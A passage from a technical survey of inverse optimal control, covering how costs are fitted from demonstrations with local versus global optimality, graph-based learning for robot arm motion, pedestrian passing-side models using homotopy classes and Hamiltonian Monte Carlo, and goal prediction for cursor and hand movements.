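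The slope of the cost there is 32u(u² − 1) − c, or about 1 − c, and the curvature is 96u² − 32, or about 61, whatever c is. The Laplace log likelihood is therefore −(1 − c)²/122 plus a constant, which is maximized at c = 1. The demonstrations lie slightly to the right of −1, and in the local fit, a pull to the right accounts for this. But that pull applies everywhere, so with c = 1 the best point on the right, u = 1.015, has a cost 2 units lower than that of the demonstrations.

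The full maximum entropy model normalizes over both basins. Its best fit is the value of c at which the average of u under the model equals −0.984. With c = 1, the model puts seven-eighths of the probability on the right, and the average is about +0.75. To match the required average, c has to fall to −2.2. Fitting the model this way turns staying on the left into a strong preference for the left.

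| Range of the integral | Fitted c | Probability of the left basin in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian around the demonstration | 1.0 | 12.5% |
| All u below zero | −0.6 | 77% |
| All u | −2.2 | 98.6% |

The right answer depends on whether the demonstrator compared the basins. If a person began on the left and made small improvements until no more were possible, as Levine and Koltun's simulated expert did, c = 1 is correct and the full model's estimate has the wrong sign. If the person considered both sides each time and still chose the left, c = 1 is hard to believe, because five independent choices of the left would then have a probability of about 3 in 100,000.

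The demonstrations alone don't show which of these happened. A researcher could find out by having the person start on the right. Someone who only makes small improvements would stay there, while someone who prefers the left would cross over.

The middle row of the table uses the exact shape of the left basin but leaves out the right one. The cost rises more gently towards the hump than away from it, so noisy choices in the left basin would average −0.973 even with c = 0. An average of −0.984 is slightly to the left of that, so the estimate is negative. The Gaussian is symmetrical, so it does not account for the uneven slope.

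A position within one basin is also weak evidence about c. In the Laplace fit, one demonstration gives an estimate of c with a standard error of √61 (about 7.8), so separating 1 from −2.2 by two standard errors would take around 24 demonstrations. In the full model, one demonstration provides about 60 times as much information about c when c is near zero, because the choice of side is also evidence. That extra information is misleading unless the person really chose a side.

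### What a local fit leaves out

Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method does not make use of global optimality when demonstrations have it, and that methods which do can learn more from each demonstration. The same trade-off arises when a robot learns hard limits on where it may go. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, prove that a robot can learn more about such limits by assuming global optimality than by assuming local optimality. They give one example in which the robot learns nothing under the local assumption and another in which it learns the same under both.

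For example, suppose a person carries a plate the long way round a table without touching anything. If the person chose the shortest allowed path, something must block the short way, but if we assume only that the path is locally optimal, the motion shows only that the long way is free. Chou and colleagues still assume only local optimality because they think it unreasonable to expect nearly globally optimal demonstrations from people who may not be experts at the task.

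A cost that fits well near the demonstrations may also be wrong elsewhere. Monfort (2017), in *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control*, points out that the usual guarantees of the maximum entropy method then hold only near the demonstrated trajectory. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, raise a similar objection to methods that use only first-order optimality conditions. These methods recover a cost for which the observed motion is locally optimal, so a controller that minimises this cost may perform badly.

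Wang and colleagues propose a condition that covers the whole state space. They look for a cost c and a value function V such that

c(x,u) + αE[V(x′)] − V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x and action u

where α discounts future costs. The left side is zero for an optimal action, so the method makes it as small as possible on the demonstrated actions. In the two-basin example, the same principle would give c = 0, where the demonstrations cost only 0.008 more than the best choice. Approximating V by polynomials turns the search into a convex problem, and the learned behaviour approaches the true behaviour as the data and the order of the polynomials grow.

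The guarantee requires known dynamics, a demonstrator whose actions are exactly optimal, and starting states that cover the entire state space. The last condition resembles the random starting points in the navigation test, but few recordings of people meet it. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a linear-quadratic regulator, a temperature-control process and an inverted pendulum, all much smaller problems than a seven-joint arm.

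Experiments with other methods show similar limits. *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested learned costs with a longer planning horizon, new starting positions, a new target and a moved gate, and found that they generalized only to situations close to the training setting. Wider sampling does not always solve the problem. In *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), a cost for placing dishes in a rack worked for new rack positions, but one for pouring succeeded less often when the target moved. The paper describes such costs as local because of the distribution the method sampled from. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) suggests only that its random sampling could avoid poor modes.

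Even with a correct cost function, a planner in a new scene has to choose which basin of attraction to start in. During learning, the demonstration already lies in the right basin, but the planner has no demonstration to start from.

This matters less when a task offers few separate routes. Park and Levine learned a cost from a recording of human running and used it to plan new runs for a simulated body with 29 degrees of freedom. Although the planner started from a simple standing motion and made only small improvements at a time, it found a run with a similar speed and stride length. With a hand-written cost for balance, forward speed and torque, the same planner produced an unstable tumble. When the body was pushed sideways with 5,000 newtons for a tenth of a second, the learned cost produced a large sideways step to avoid a fall. A cost that only penalised departures from the recorded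 run made the body slide sideways with very large torques.

Park and Levine suggest that learning shaped the cost so that the planner encountered fewer poor local optima. Their choice of features may also have helped. Park and Levine gave each foot a separate learned target for each quarter of the stride and penalised departures from the recorded arm swing at every time step. These features already contain much of the rhythm of running, and the hand-written cost had no comparable features. Park and Levine call the results preliminary.

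### Learning the route on a graph

A robot arm in a cluttered scene has many separate routes to its target, and a smooth path without collisions may still be one that people dislike, for instance because it carries a drink over a laptop. In 2014, Byravan, Montfort and colleagues, in *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration*, proposed to learn the choice of route on a coarse graph and to leave the details to a continuous method. It works as follows:

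1. Draw a straight line between the start and goal postures in the space of joint angles. Sample 210,000 postures around it, with a wider spread and more samples near the middle, and connect each to its 15 nearest neighbours.
2. Replace each demonstration by a short path through the graph that stays close to it.
3. Fit the maximum entropy model to these paths with the same kind of backward recursion as for the roads of Pittsburgh.
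4. In a new scene, build a new graph, pick or sample paths with the learned cost, and smooth them.

The graph depends only on the start and goal, so the method can build one where no demonstration exists. In the 2014 version, the smoothing step used the exact linear-quadratic recursion with an added quadratic penalty for straying from the graph path. The method learned the weights of this penalty from the demonstrations too.

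Four people each demonstrated three tasks, 16 times per task, by moving a seven-joint arm through the motion. Byravan and colleagues trained on 70% of the demonstrations and tested on the rest and on randomly generated scenes. A motion counted as a success if it avoided collisions and satisfied a measure of the task.

| Task | Success on held-out demonstrations | Success in random scenes |
|---|---|---|
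| Approach an object from the right | 90% | 96% |
| Approach an object from the left | 88% | 86% |
| Carry a full can without spilling | 66% | 58% |

The task with the can was harder because the graph is too sparse to represent small changes in tilt. Without the smoothing step, the success rate on the held-out demonstrations was only 45%. The test for success was also strict, because the can's greatest tilt had to be smaller than in the human demonstration.

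In *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, a year later, Byravan, Monfort and colleagues replaced the smoothing step with a planner that minimises the learned cost plus a penalty on acceleration. They used two seven-joint robots, about 50 demonstrations per task and roughly 100 features, most of which recorded the range a distance or angle fell into. The new third task was to carry a cup upright without passing over electronic devices. All numbers in the table are averages over held-out scenes, and lower is better.

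| Method | Approach: points on wrong side (%) | Can: tilt (degrees) | Cup: points in collision (%) | Cup: points above electronics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Planner that only avoids obstacles | 57 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| Cheapest graph path, no refinement | 45 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Refined from random starting paths | 27 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Refined from the cheapest graph path | 29 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
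| Refined from 25 sampled graph paths | 25 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

In the first task, the arm started on the wrong side of the object, so no method could reach zero. Refinement improved every measure, and the best version beat the human demonstrators on all of them except collisions. The planner's movements are free of hand tremor, so it can hold a cup more steadily than the people who demonstrated the task.

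The random starting paths did nearly as well as the sampled graph paths, and slightly better than the single lowest-cost graph path on three of the four measures. For these tasks, the graph was useful mainly for learning the cost function. When planning a new motion, trying several starts and keeping the lowest-cost result mattered more than starting from the best route on the graph. Byravan and colleagues see this as an advantage because random paths take little computation to generate. The graph still helped in some cases, such as carrying the can, where the arm was in collision at 0.5% of points after graph starts and 4.7% after random starts.

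Byravan and colleagues also tried to learn the cost without the graph. They used the local planner to plan a trajectory under the current weights, compared its features with those of the demonstrations, and adjusted the weights. Learning did not converge from a straight-line start or several random starts, or even when it began with the cost learned on the graph. A small change in the weights can make the planner settle in a different local minimum, so the trajectory's features change abruptly and the gradient becomes unreliable.

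They expect similar trouble with Levine and Koltun's method, but the experiment does not test it. That method never plans during learning, so it has no such jumps. It would have failed here for a different reason, because most of the features switch between zero and one and so have no useful derivatives. A fair comparison would need smooth versions of the features.

The graph would be coarse if its 210,000 postures were spread evenly over seven joints. Each joint would have fewer than six positions, about 60 degrees apart for a joint that can turn a full circle. Sampling near the straight line makes the spacing finer there, but it assumes that people stay near that line. The number of postures needed to keep the same spacing grows exponentially with the number of joints. For each new start and goal, the robot also has to build a new graph and compute the features at every posture.

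The postures contain no velocities or torques, so the graph cannot be used to learn how much a person cares about speed or effort. In the 2015 version, Byravan and colleagues set the weight on smoothness by hand. The sampling also affects the model's predictions, because more paths run through the densely sampled regions. The choice of coordinates has a similar effect in a continuous model.

Summing over all the paths in the graph also brings back the assumption that the demonstrator compared them, so a habit of approaching from the right would look like a preference in the fit. In the approach tasks, the instructions specified the side, so the choice was real. If demonstrators are free to choose their own route, a researcher would first have to find out whether they considered the others.

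## Most likely trajectories and the choice of passing left or right (2012 to 2016)

When Byravan and colleagues tried to learn a cost without a graph, they compared the demonstrations with a single planned trajectory instead of an average over all trajectories, and the search did not converge. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used the same shortcut in 2015 to learn driving styles from people's own driving. In the gradient, it sets

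E[f(τ)] ≈ f(τ*)

where τ* is the trajectory with the lowest cost under the current weights. Learning then needs only a planner, with no Hessians to compute and no samples to draw:

1. Describe the trajectory by a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that join at control points. Move the control points by gradient steps until the cost stops falling.
2. Compute the features of the resulting trajectory and subtract the demonstrated ones.
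3. Add a small multiple of the difference to the weights and return to step 1.

The result depends on where the optimiser starts. Gradient steps rarely carry a path across an obstacle, so an optimiser that starts from the demonstration finds the best trajectory on the demonstrated side. Small changes in the weights then normally move that trajectory only slightly. Byravan and colleagues used straight-line and random starts, which did not have this advantage.

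In his dissertation, *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation*, Kuderer (2015) calls the shortcut a maximum likelihood approximation. The demonstrations for the driving work came from real motorways, where a driver has only a few separate options, such as changing lanes or staying in lane. Within each option, the possible trajectories vary smoothly in speed and acceleration. These conditions suit a method that works with one trajectory at a time.

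### The missing variance

The shortcut cannot always match the demonstrated means, as the earlier throttle example shows. The cost there is a(u − 1)² + bu², and the demonstrations at 0.7 and 0.9 give means of 0.05 for (u − 1)² and 0.65 for u². No single throttle setting produces both means, because u² equals 0.65 at u = 0.806, where (u − 1)² is 0.038 rather than 0.05.

Suppose the loop starts at the correct weights, a = 40 and b = 10. The best setting is 0.8, with features of 0.04 and 0.64. Both features are 0.01 below their averages in the demonstrations, a gap equal to the demonstrations' variance, so the update lowers both weights even though they were correct. With a step size of 10, they fall to about 28 and 7 after 100 updates, and they keep falling. The best setting changes only from 0.800 to 0.804, because it depends only on the ratio of the weights, which stays nearly constant.

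The same thing happens with any features. Multiplying the feature difference by the weights gives

θ·(f(τ*) − f̃) = cost of the planned trajectory − average cost of the demonstrations

If the planner finds the true minimum, this is never positive, so for small enough steps each update shortens the weight vector unless every demonstration is exactly optimal. When the cost is quadratic, the expected cost under the full model exceeds the minimum by half a unit per independent direction, and the shortcut leaves out this excess.

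For a quadratic cost, the exact correction is to add ½ tr(H⁻¹Hₖ), the last term of the Laplace gradient, to feature k of the planned trajectory. In the example this is ½ × 2/100 = 0.01 for each feature, the amount that was missing. But the correction needs second derivatives, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

Fixing the overall scale of the weights in advance takes less computation. If the sum a + b stays constant, the loop settles at the correct ratio of 4 to 1. If a² + b² stays constant instead, it settles at about 4.1 to 1. The choice of normalisation can therefore affect the learned trade-off, although the difference is small here.

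Losing the scale matters a great deal for prediction, because the scale reflects how consistently people choose. A robot needs it to estimate how far a person may stray from the best path, or how likely a car is to change lanes. A self-driving car has to carry out only one trajectory, and the ratios are enough to choose it.

Even the ratios can be wrong if random variation affects some features more than others. Suppose jitter adds 0.1 to the mean of u² and nothing to the mean of (u − 1)². With a + b fixed, the loop now settles on a best throttle of 0.85. The person appears to accept high throttle settings when their foot was actually unsteady. Tremor would affect a weight on squared acceleration in the same way, because optimal paths contain no tremor, and the planned motion would be too harsh. Smoothing the recordings first would reduce the problem, but it might also remove accelerations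 that the person intended.

### Two people in a corridor

Two people walking towards each other in a corridor can pass comfortably on the right or on the left. If 62% of recorded pairs pass on the right, a single planned trajectory cannot match that proportion, because it passes on the right either always or never. Training would raise and lower a weight on the passing side until both sides scored the same, and the planned side would then flip back and forth.

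A homotopy class is a set of trajectories that one can deform into each other without a collision. For several people, the trajectory is a composite one that gives everyone's position at every moment. When two people pass each other, passing on the right and passing on the left belong to different classes, because deforming one into the other would put both people in the same place at the same time.

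The direction in which an arrow from one person to the other turns shows which side they pass on. During the encounter, the arrow turns half a circle, anticlockwise if they pass on the right and clockwise if they pass on the left. Wobbles along the way do not change the total angle if the start and end positions stay the same. For a fixed obstacle, the same calculation uses the arrow from the walker to a point inside the obstacle.

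In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues treat the list of these angles as a full description of the homotopy class. Kuderer's dissertation, however, shows two paths that go around two obstacles with identical total angles but in a different order, so neither can be deformed into the other. The angles identify only the homology class, which ignores order. Kuderer considers this a reasonable approximation in most practical situations, and it probably is for someone walking down an office corridor.

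### From point masses to sampling

The University of Freiburg group that developed this approach gives everyone in an encounter a shared cost, which rises with travel time, squared speed, squared acceleration and closeness to walls and other people. Each person's path is a cubic spline, with a position and a velocity at each control point. With ten control points per person, describing the paths of four people takes up to 160 numbers. Using a shared cost means assuming that people cooperate to make the encounter comfortable for everyone. Kretzschmar and colleagues say that this assumption would fail in an evacuation, for example. Models that give each person a separate cost come later.

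The penalty for closeness is the time integral of the inverse squared distance between two people. If they walk in opposite directions on parallel lines b metres apart, at a combined speed of v metres per second, the integral is π/(bv). Kretzschmar and colleagues count each pair twice, so the penalty for two people each walking at 1.4 metres per second is 2.2 when they pass a metre apart and 4.5 when they pass half a metre apart. The penalty grows without limit as b approaches zero, so a gradient optimiser that starts with the two people passing on the right will not switch them to the left.

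*Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012) applied the maximum entropy method to whole trajectories of interacting pedestrians. According to the 2016 paper, the 2012 method approximated the distribution by point masses at its modes, optimising one composite trajectory in each class and giving it all of that class's probability. This approximation can represent a mixture of passing left and right, but not the variation within each class.

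Kretzschmar and colleagues report that the point masses underestimate the features and therefore give too much probability to very unlikely classes. Suppose a single feature measures discomfort, and the best trajectory scores 4 on the right and 6 on the left. Everyone passes on the right, but their trajectories vary around the best one and have a mean score of 4.5. Two point masses can match this mean only if the left gets 25% of the probability, which requires a feature weight of 0.55. Now suppose that the feature rises quadratically in ten directions around each optimum. The variation then adds 5/θ to the mean, where θ is the weight, so the correct weight is 10 and the chance of passing on the left is about two in a billion.

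Sampling can supply the missing variation. Kretzschmar, Kuderer and Burgard (2014), in *Learning to predict trajectories of cooperatively navigating agents*, had already turned to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm that draws samples from a distribution with the help of its gradient, and the 2016 paper describes the method in full. Treat the list of spline numbers x as the position of a ball that rolls on a landscape whose height is the cost C(x). One sample takes four steps:

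1. Draw a random momentum v from a standard Gaussian.
2. Change v by −½ε∇C(x), change x by εv, and change v by −½ε∇C(x) again, where ε is a small step size.
3. Repeat step 2 a set number of times.
4. Compare the total energy, C(x) + ½|v|², before and after. Accept the new x with probability exp(energy before − energy after), or always if the energy has not risen. Otherwise keep the old x.

If the computer could simulate the rolling ball exactly, the energy would never change and every sample would be accepted. Step 4 corrects for the errors that come from finite steps.

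In the throttle example with weights of 40 and 10, a ball that starts at 0.8 with a momentum of 1 rolls as far as 0.9 or 0.7 before it turns back. The samples have a variance of 0.01, so their average features include the part the single trajectory left out. With 200 independent samples, the typical error in this variance is about 10%.

The gradient lets the ball travel a long way between samples. Suppose the cost has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The steep direction limits the step size to less than 0.2. With steps of 0.1, the ball takes about 16 steps to swing from the lowest point to its turning point in the shallow direction. A random walk with the same step size would take about 100 steps to cover one unit in that direction. The method requires first derivatives of the features but not second derivatives.

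In principle, the samples could eventually reach every class. In practice, the low-probability region between two classes, where people nearly collide, stops the ball. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore run a separate chain of samples in each class they consider, and start it at the best trajectory of that class. (Importance sampling and Langevin sampling deal with the same integral in other ways, which a later section describes.)

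### How probable each side is

Suppose the best way to pass on the right costs 4.0 and the best way to pass on the left costs 4.5. Comparing only the two optima gives the right a probability of

exp(−4.0)/(exp(−4.0) + exp(−4.5)) = 62%

and the left 38%. But the full maximum entropy model compares the integrals of exp(−cost) over the two classes. Each integral is roughly exp(−lowest cost) times a volume, which measures how much room there is for trajectories that are nearly as good as the best one. If a wall leaves less room on the right, so that the volume there is half as large, the probabilities become 45% for the right and 55% for the left. Halving the volume has the same effect as adding log 2, or about 0.69, to the cost, and this outweighs the difference of 0.5.

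Whether people behave like this is an empirical question. Someone whose steps are imprecise may well prefer a wider gap, but the volume should not matter to someone who simply picks the best path. The volume also depends on the choice of coordinates, as densities do in any continuous model.

The 2016 model does not settle the question, because it never computes the volumes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives average features within a class without giving the integral over that class. Kretzschmar and colleagues instead fit a second maximum entropy model to the classes themselves:

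P(ψ) = exp(−w·g(ψ)) / (sum of the same expression over all classes)

Here ψ is a class, g(ψ) its features and w a separate set of weights. The features include the direction in which people turn around each other, the number of groups of companions that someone walks through, and the cost of the best trajectory in the class. Computing the group feature requires knowing which people belong together. The turning feature can capture a local custom. If 62% of people pass on the right when both sides are equally comfortable, the fitted cost of passing on the left is 0.49 units higher.

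With a weight of 1 on the lowest cost and no other features, this model reproduces the 62 to 38 split. To reproduce a 45 to 55 split, it would need either a negative weight on the lowest cost or another feature that accounts for the lack of room on the right. A feature for the width of the gap would be easy to add if the data showed such a preference.

Kuderer's dissertation describes learning in two stages. The first stage fits the weights on speed, acceleration and distance by comparing the observed features in each demonstration with their average over the class that the people chose. This assumes that the same weights apply in every class. The second stage holds these weights fixed and learns w from the choices of class.

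This division addresses a problem from the previous section, where a person who always stayed in the left basin seemed to strongly prefer it under the full model. In the Freiburg model, the weight on the turning direction can account for a habit of passing on the right without distorting the weights on distance or effort. The first stage corresponds to the fit that integrated over a single basin. The division also loses information, because a real choice between a short path past a crowd and a long empty one would show how people trade distance against closeness. The first stage ignores that evidence, and the second can use it only to adjust the weight on the total cost.

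### How many classes there are

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair can pass on the left or on the right. Three people have up to 8 combinations, five have 1,024, and ten have about 35 trillion. Adding a pillar that each of five people can pass on either side multiplies their 1,024 combinations by 32. These counts leave out paths that circle someone completely and treat classes that differ only in order as the same.

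Most combinations involve long detours or concern people who never come close to one another, so the Freiburg method generates only those that are likely to matter. It begins by drawing a Voronoi diagram of the fixed obstacles, made up of the lines that run midway between the nearest obstacles. These lines become the edges of a graph, and the points where they meet become its nodes. A room with l obstacles gives at most 2l nodes and 3l edges. Every path through this graph that visits no node twice represents a different way around the obstacles, so a search for the k shortest paths returns k different classes. For a fixed k, the computation grows only slightly faster than the number of obstacles.

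Next, the method looks for pairs of people whose paths come close together. For each pair, it adds a version in which they pass on the other side, and it continues until all collisions are resolved. An optimiser then improves one composite trajectory per class.

The search ranks routes around obstacles by length rather than by the learned cost. If people prefer a wide hall to a shorter but crowded passage, the k shortest paths could leave out the route most of them take. A larger k makes this less likely, but each added route requires another optimisation and, during learning, another set of samples. Choosing a small k therefore means assuming, before any learning, that the routes people prefer are among the shortest.

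### Tests with pedestrians

Kretzschmar and colleagues tested the model on two sets of recordings. For the first, four people spent an hour walking around an area of about 11 by 8 metres. They read and memorised newspaper articles at numbered places and all moved on at a signal, so they often had to avoid each other. This recording gave 81 composite trajectories. The second set, 12 minutes recorded at a hotel entrance, gave 71 composite trajectories of three to five pedestrians.

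The comparison included the 2012 version with point masses and two other crowd models. The social forces model treats pedestrians as particles attracted to a goal and repelled by obstacles and other people. In the reciprocal velocity obstacles model, each person avoids velocities that would lead to a collision and makes half of the necessary correction. Kretzschmar and colleagues fitted the parameters of both crowd models to the same features. They split each set of recordings into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four.

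The sampling version had the lowest errors on both sets, in the features and in the predicted positions over the next four seconds. Kretzschmar and colleagues point out that the feature comparison favours it because the two crowd models are not designed to match features. The position error, in metres, is a fairer measure. However, all the methods received each person's final recorded position as the goal, so the test covers predicting how people walk to a known place, not where they intend to go.

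Ten people also watched 40 animations each and judged whether real pedestrians or a computer had produced them. The animations came in equal numbers from four sources.

| Source of the animation | Judged to be human |
|---|---|
| Recorded people | 79% |
| Sampling version (2016) | 68% |
| Point masses (2012) | 40% |
| Social forces | 35% |

The improvement from 40% to 68% is statistically significant at the 95% level and is the best evidence in this work that variation within a class matters. Each source received 100 judgements. If these were independent, the remaining 11-point gap between the model and real people would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the test does not establish whether people can tell the model's pedestrians from real ones.

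A robotic wheelchair used the learned model in an office corridor. Drawing samples takes too long while it is moving, so the wheelchair optimises one trajectory in each class and follows the one from the most probable class. A single trajectory per class is enough here because learning has already taken the variation into account. The wheelchair repeats this process five times a second and typically looks ten seconds ahead. In one run, the model predicted that a pedestrian would pass an obstacle on one side, but the pedestrian insisted on the other, so the wheelchair updated its prediction and gave way.

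In simulation, Kretzschmar and colleagues compared the method with A*, a standard path search that here assumed people keep walking at a constant velocity. They recorded two pedestrians avoiding a third person in a hallway, replayed the two pedestrians' movements, and let each planner control the third person. They averaged the results over ten scenarios.

| Planner | Smallest distance (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Time steps without a path |
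|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0% |
| A*, planned distance of 0.2 m | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1% |
| A*, planned distance of 0.8 m | 0.38 | 0.27 | 60% |

A* either came too close to pedestrians or spent most of its time standing still. The learned model had an advantage because it predicts that people will step aside, and the replayed pedestrians had already done so for someone else. They could not react to the simulated robot or refuse to cooperate with it. The test shows that predicting cooperation helps when people do cooperate. It is weak evidence for the learned weights, because a planner with hand-set weights and the same prediction might have done as well.

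### Learning the class directly

Later work often keeps the division into classes but predicts the class without a cost function. Wakulicz (2023) forecasts a trajectory's homotopy class using variable-order Markov processes, which predict the next item in a sequence from a varying number of earlier ones. By 2025, some planners for robots in crowds chose the class with a neural network trained on recordings of people, then used an optimiser to find the path within it. Others optimise a trajectory in each of several classes at once and carry out the best. For traffic, many prediction models encode each vehicle's past motion together with the map and produce possible future motions directly.

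These networks need neither a partition function nor a list of features for the choice of side, and they can pick up cues that nobody thought to include. But they do not produce weights that a researcher can read or change. With a learned cost function, an engineer who wants a hospital wheelchair to keep farther from people can raise one weight and plan again. A network that has learned only which side people choose would need new demonstrations or a separate rule.

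## Predicting human movement under motor noise and imperfect sensing (since 2012)

The pedestrian models were given each person's destination in advance. A robot that hands tools to a worker, or a program that enlarges the button a user is about to click, has to infer the destination from the first part of the movement. From 2012, researchers used the linear-quadratic model for this because its exact recursion is fast enough to run for many possible goals during the movement.

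### From a partial movement to a goal

Suppose a researcher has learned a cost from complete movements with known goals, and only the final cost depends on the goal G. Running the backward recursion once for each candidate goal gives one policy per goal. Bayes' rule then turns the densities of the observed actions into goal probabilities:

P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) · p(a₁|s₁,G) ⋯ p(aₜ|sₜ,G)

Here P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the movement starts. With deterministic dynamics, each factor is exp(V_G(s) − c(s,a) − V_G(s′)), where V_G is the value function for goal G. The intermediate values cancel in the product, and the running costs are the same for every goal, which leaves

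P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) exp(V_G(start) − V_G(now))

A goal becomes more probable when the movement has lowered the remaining cost of reaching it by more than that of reaching the other goals. The calculation must include the remaining cost at the start, because otherwise a nearby goal would look likely before the hand had moved.

In a small example, a cursor starts midway between two buttons, one 10 centimetres to its left and the other 10 centimetres to its right. The user takes ten time steps, each shifting the cursor by u at a cost of 0.5u², and the final cost is the squared distance from the chosen button. With n steps left, the recursion gives V_G(x) = (x − G)²/(1 + 2n) plus a constant that is the same for both buttons, where x and G are the positions of the cursor and button relative to the starting point. If the priors are equal, the log odds for the right-hand button are 40x/(1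 + 2n).

| Steps left | Probability of the right button at 0.5 cm to the right | At 1 cm to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76% | 91% |
| 5 | 86% | 97% |
| 2 | 98% | 99.97% |

If the user had clicked the left button three times as often in the past, the 91% would fall to 78%. Doubling both weights instead would raise the 91% to 99%. Anything that distorts the scale of the weights therefore makes the predictions over- or underconfident.

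The 98% in the bottom row looks too high, since a cursor half a centimetre off centre is nearly as far from one button as from the other. The model assumes that the user will cover the remaining distance in two steps, and under a quadratic cost, covering 10.5 centimetres in two steps has a much higher cost than covering 9.5. A more natural explanation for the cursor's position is that the user is slow. With ten steps left, the same position would give only 72%. A usable predictor therefore has to infer the duration of the movement along with its goal.

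### Cursors and hands

Many techniques that make clicking easier change the interface around the likely target, so they require accurate predictions of that target. Simple prediction methods are often inaccurate when many targets lie close together. In *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell (2012) treated recorded pointing movements as approximate solutions to control problems and learned from them how a cursor approaches its target. They report more accurate predictions of the intended target.

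A linear-quadratic cost describes pointing reasonably well. Fischer (2020), in *An Optimal Control Model of Mouse Pointing Using the LQR*, fitted one to 7,702 mouse movements by 12 users. The cost penalised distance from the target and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The model explained the data significantly better than two older models of pointing. It assumes that users act optimally, so the result supports the form of the cost but not the maximum entropy account of users' errors.

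*Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*, by Monfort, Liu and Ziebart (2015), studied hand movement instead of on-screen movement. The data were 120 depth-camera videos of people doing household tasks such as making cereal or taking medicine. The ten-dimensional state contained the hand's position, velocity and acceleration along three axes, plus a constant 1 that allows linear terms in the cost. The actions were velocities, which keeps the dynamics linear.

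The cost had two parts. A running cost covered only velocity and acceleration, and a final cost covered only the distance between the hand's last position and the goal. Bowls and cups stood in different places in different videos, and a running cost on position would have tied the model to the places it had seen. Monfort and colleagues fitted a separate pair of cost matrices to each of nine types of movement, such as reaching, pouring and drinking. (What they call a cost enters their equations as a reward, so its sign has to be reversed.)

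The program then applied Bayes' rule to combinations of goal, type of movement and duration. It estimated the duration by dividing the distance to each candidate goal by the average distance people covered per time step in that type of movement. The prior combined two simple predictors, one that favoured targets close to the hand and one that predicted the next type of movement from the previous two. These predictors also served as baselines, both alone and together.

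Monfort and colleagues trained on 90% of the sequences and tested on the remaining 10%, which contained 63 movements. They scored the predictions with log loss, the average negative log of the probability given to the right answer. The linear-quadratic model with the full prior did best. The predictor based on the sequence of movements did poorly alone, with a log loss of 4.54, but using it as the prior improved the linear-quadratic model.

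The table shows how often the most probable goal had the right type of movement. The baseline is a 2013 method by Koppula and Saxena, which learns how people's activities relate to the objects around them.

| Method and share of the movement observed | Accuracy with given start and end times (%) | Accuracy with inferred times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic, 20% | 80.9 | 66.7 |
| Linear-quadratic, 40% | 82.5 | 69.8 |
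| Linear-quadratic, 60% | 84.1 | 76.1 |
| Linear-quadratic, 80% | 90.4 | 77.8 |
| Linear-quadratic, 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Koppula and Saxena, 100% | 86.0 | 68.2 |

Early predictions are the useful ones for a robot, and 81% after a fifth of the movement is a good result for nine classes. But the program had information on whether the hand was holding an object, and used it to rule out some types of movement. The result is only loosely comparable with the older method's, because Koppula and Saxena used the original labels, while Monfort and colleagues merged "moving" with whatever came next, split "opening" in two and dropped movements without a goal. They argue that merging made the early part of each movement harder to classify.

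The perfect score at the end is limited evidence of predictive skill, because by then the hand is at its target and little remains to predict. Monfort and colleagues also describe using the true endpoint of the hand's movement as the target for placing an object, alongside points chosen at random on the surfaces in the scene. If the candidates in the test included the true endpoint, its presence revealed the answer. Even without that problem, 63 correct answers out of 63 are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5%.

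The program processed all 63 test movements in 1.05 seconds on a laptop processor, and training took less than an hour. *Probabilistic Intentionality Prediction for Target Selection* nevertheless criticises inverse optimal control for cursors for requiring heavy computation and a lot of training, and for restricting the cursor's movement too much. Its own simpler algorithms can sometimes identify the target from a fifth of the cursor's track. The amount of computation may matter on a small device, but the restriction on movement seems the more serious objection, since a quadratic cost cannot describe a hand that goes around an obstacle.

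Fitting the cost weights to whole trajectories may not give the best weights for telling two goals apart. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, therefore chose the weights that make the true goals most probable, and report better goal predictions on a pointing task and on the same household videos. In the two-button case, such a fit would lower the weights if the model were overconfident. Because the weights are chosen to predict goals, there is less reason to read them as a description of what the person cares about.

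### Noise that looks like preference

In the maximum entropy model, all variation that does not come from the environment comes from imprecise choice. Human movement also varies because muscles do not carry out commands exactly, and their errors grow with the size of the command. Sensing position through the eyes and joints is also inexact. As Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, a maximum entropy policy does not distinguish these sources of variation. Jitter in the recorded actions mainly shrinks the scale of the fitted weights, as an earlier example showed, but errors in sensing and in the muscles can also change the ratios between the weights.

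In the wrist example with cost x² + u², where x is the distance from the intended path, the steady gain is 0.618. If the person cannot see x exactly but acts optimally on a best estimate of it, and errors in the estimate account for half of the variance of x, then the estimate is on average half the true distance. Regressing the actions on the true positions therefore gives a gain of 0.309. Applying the earlier formulas to this gain gives w/r = 0.14, when the true ratio is 1. The person appears to give accuracy, relative to effort, about one-seventh of the weight they actually give it.

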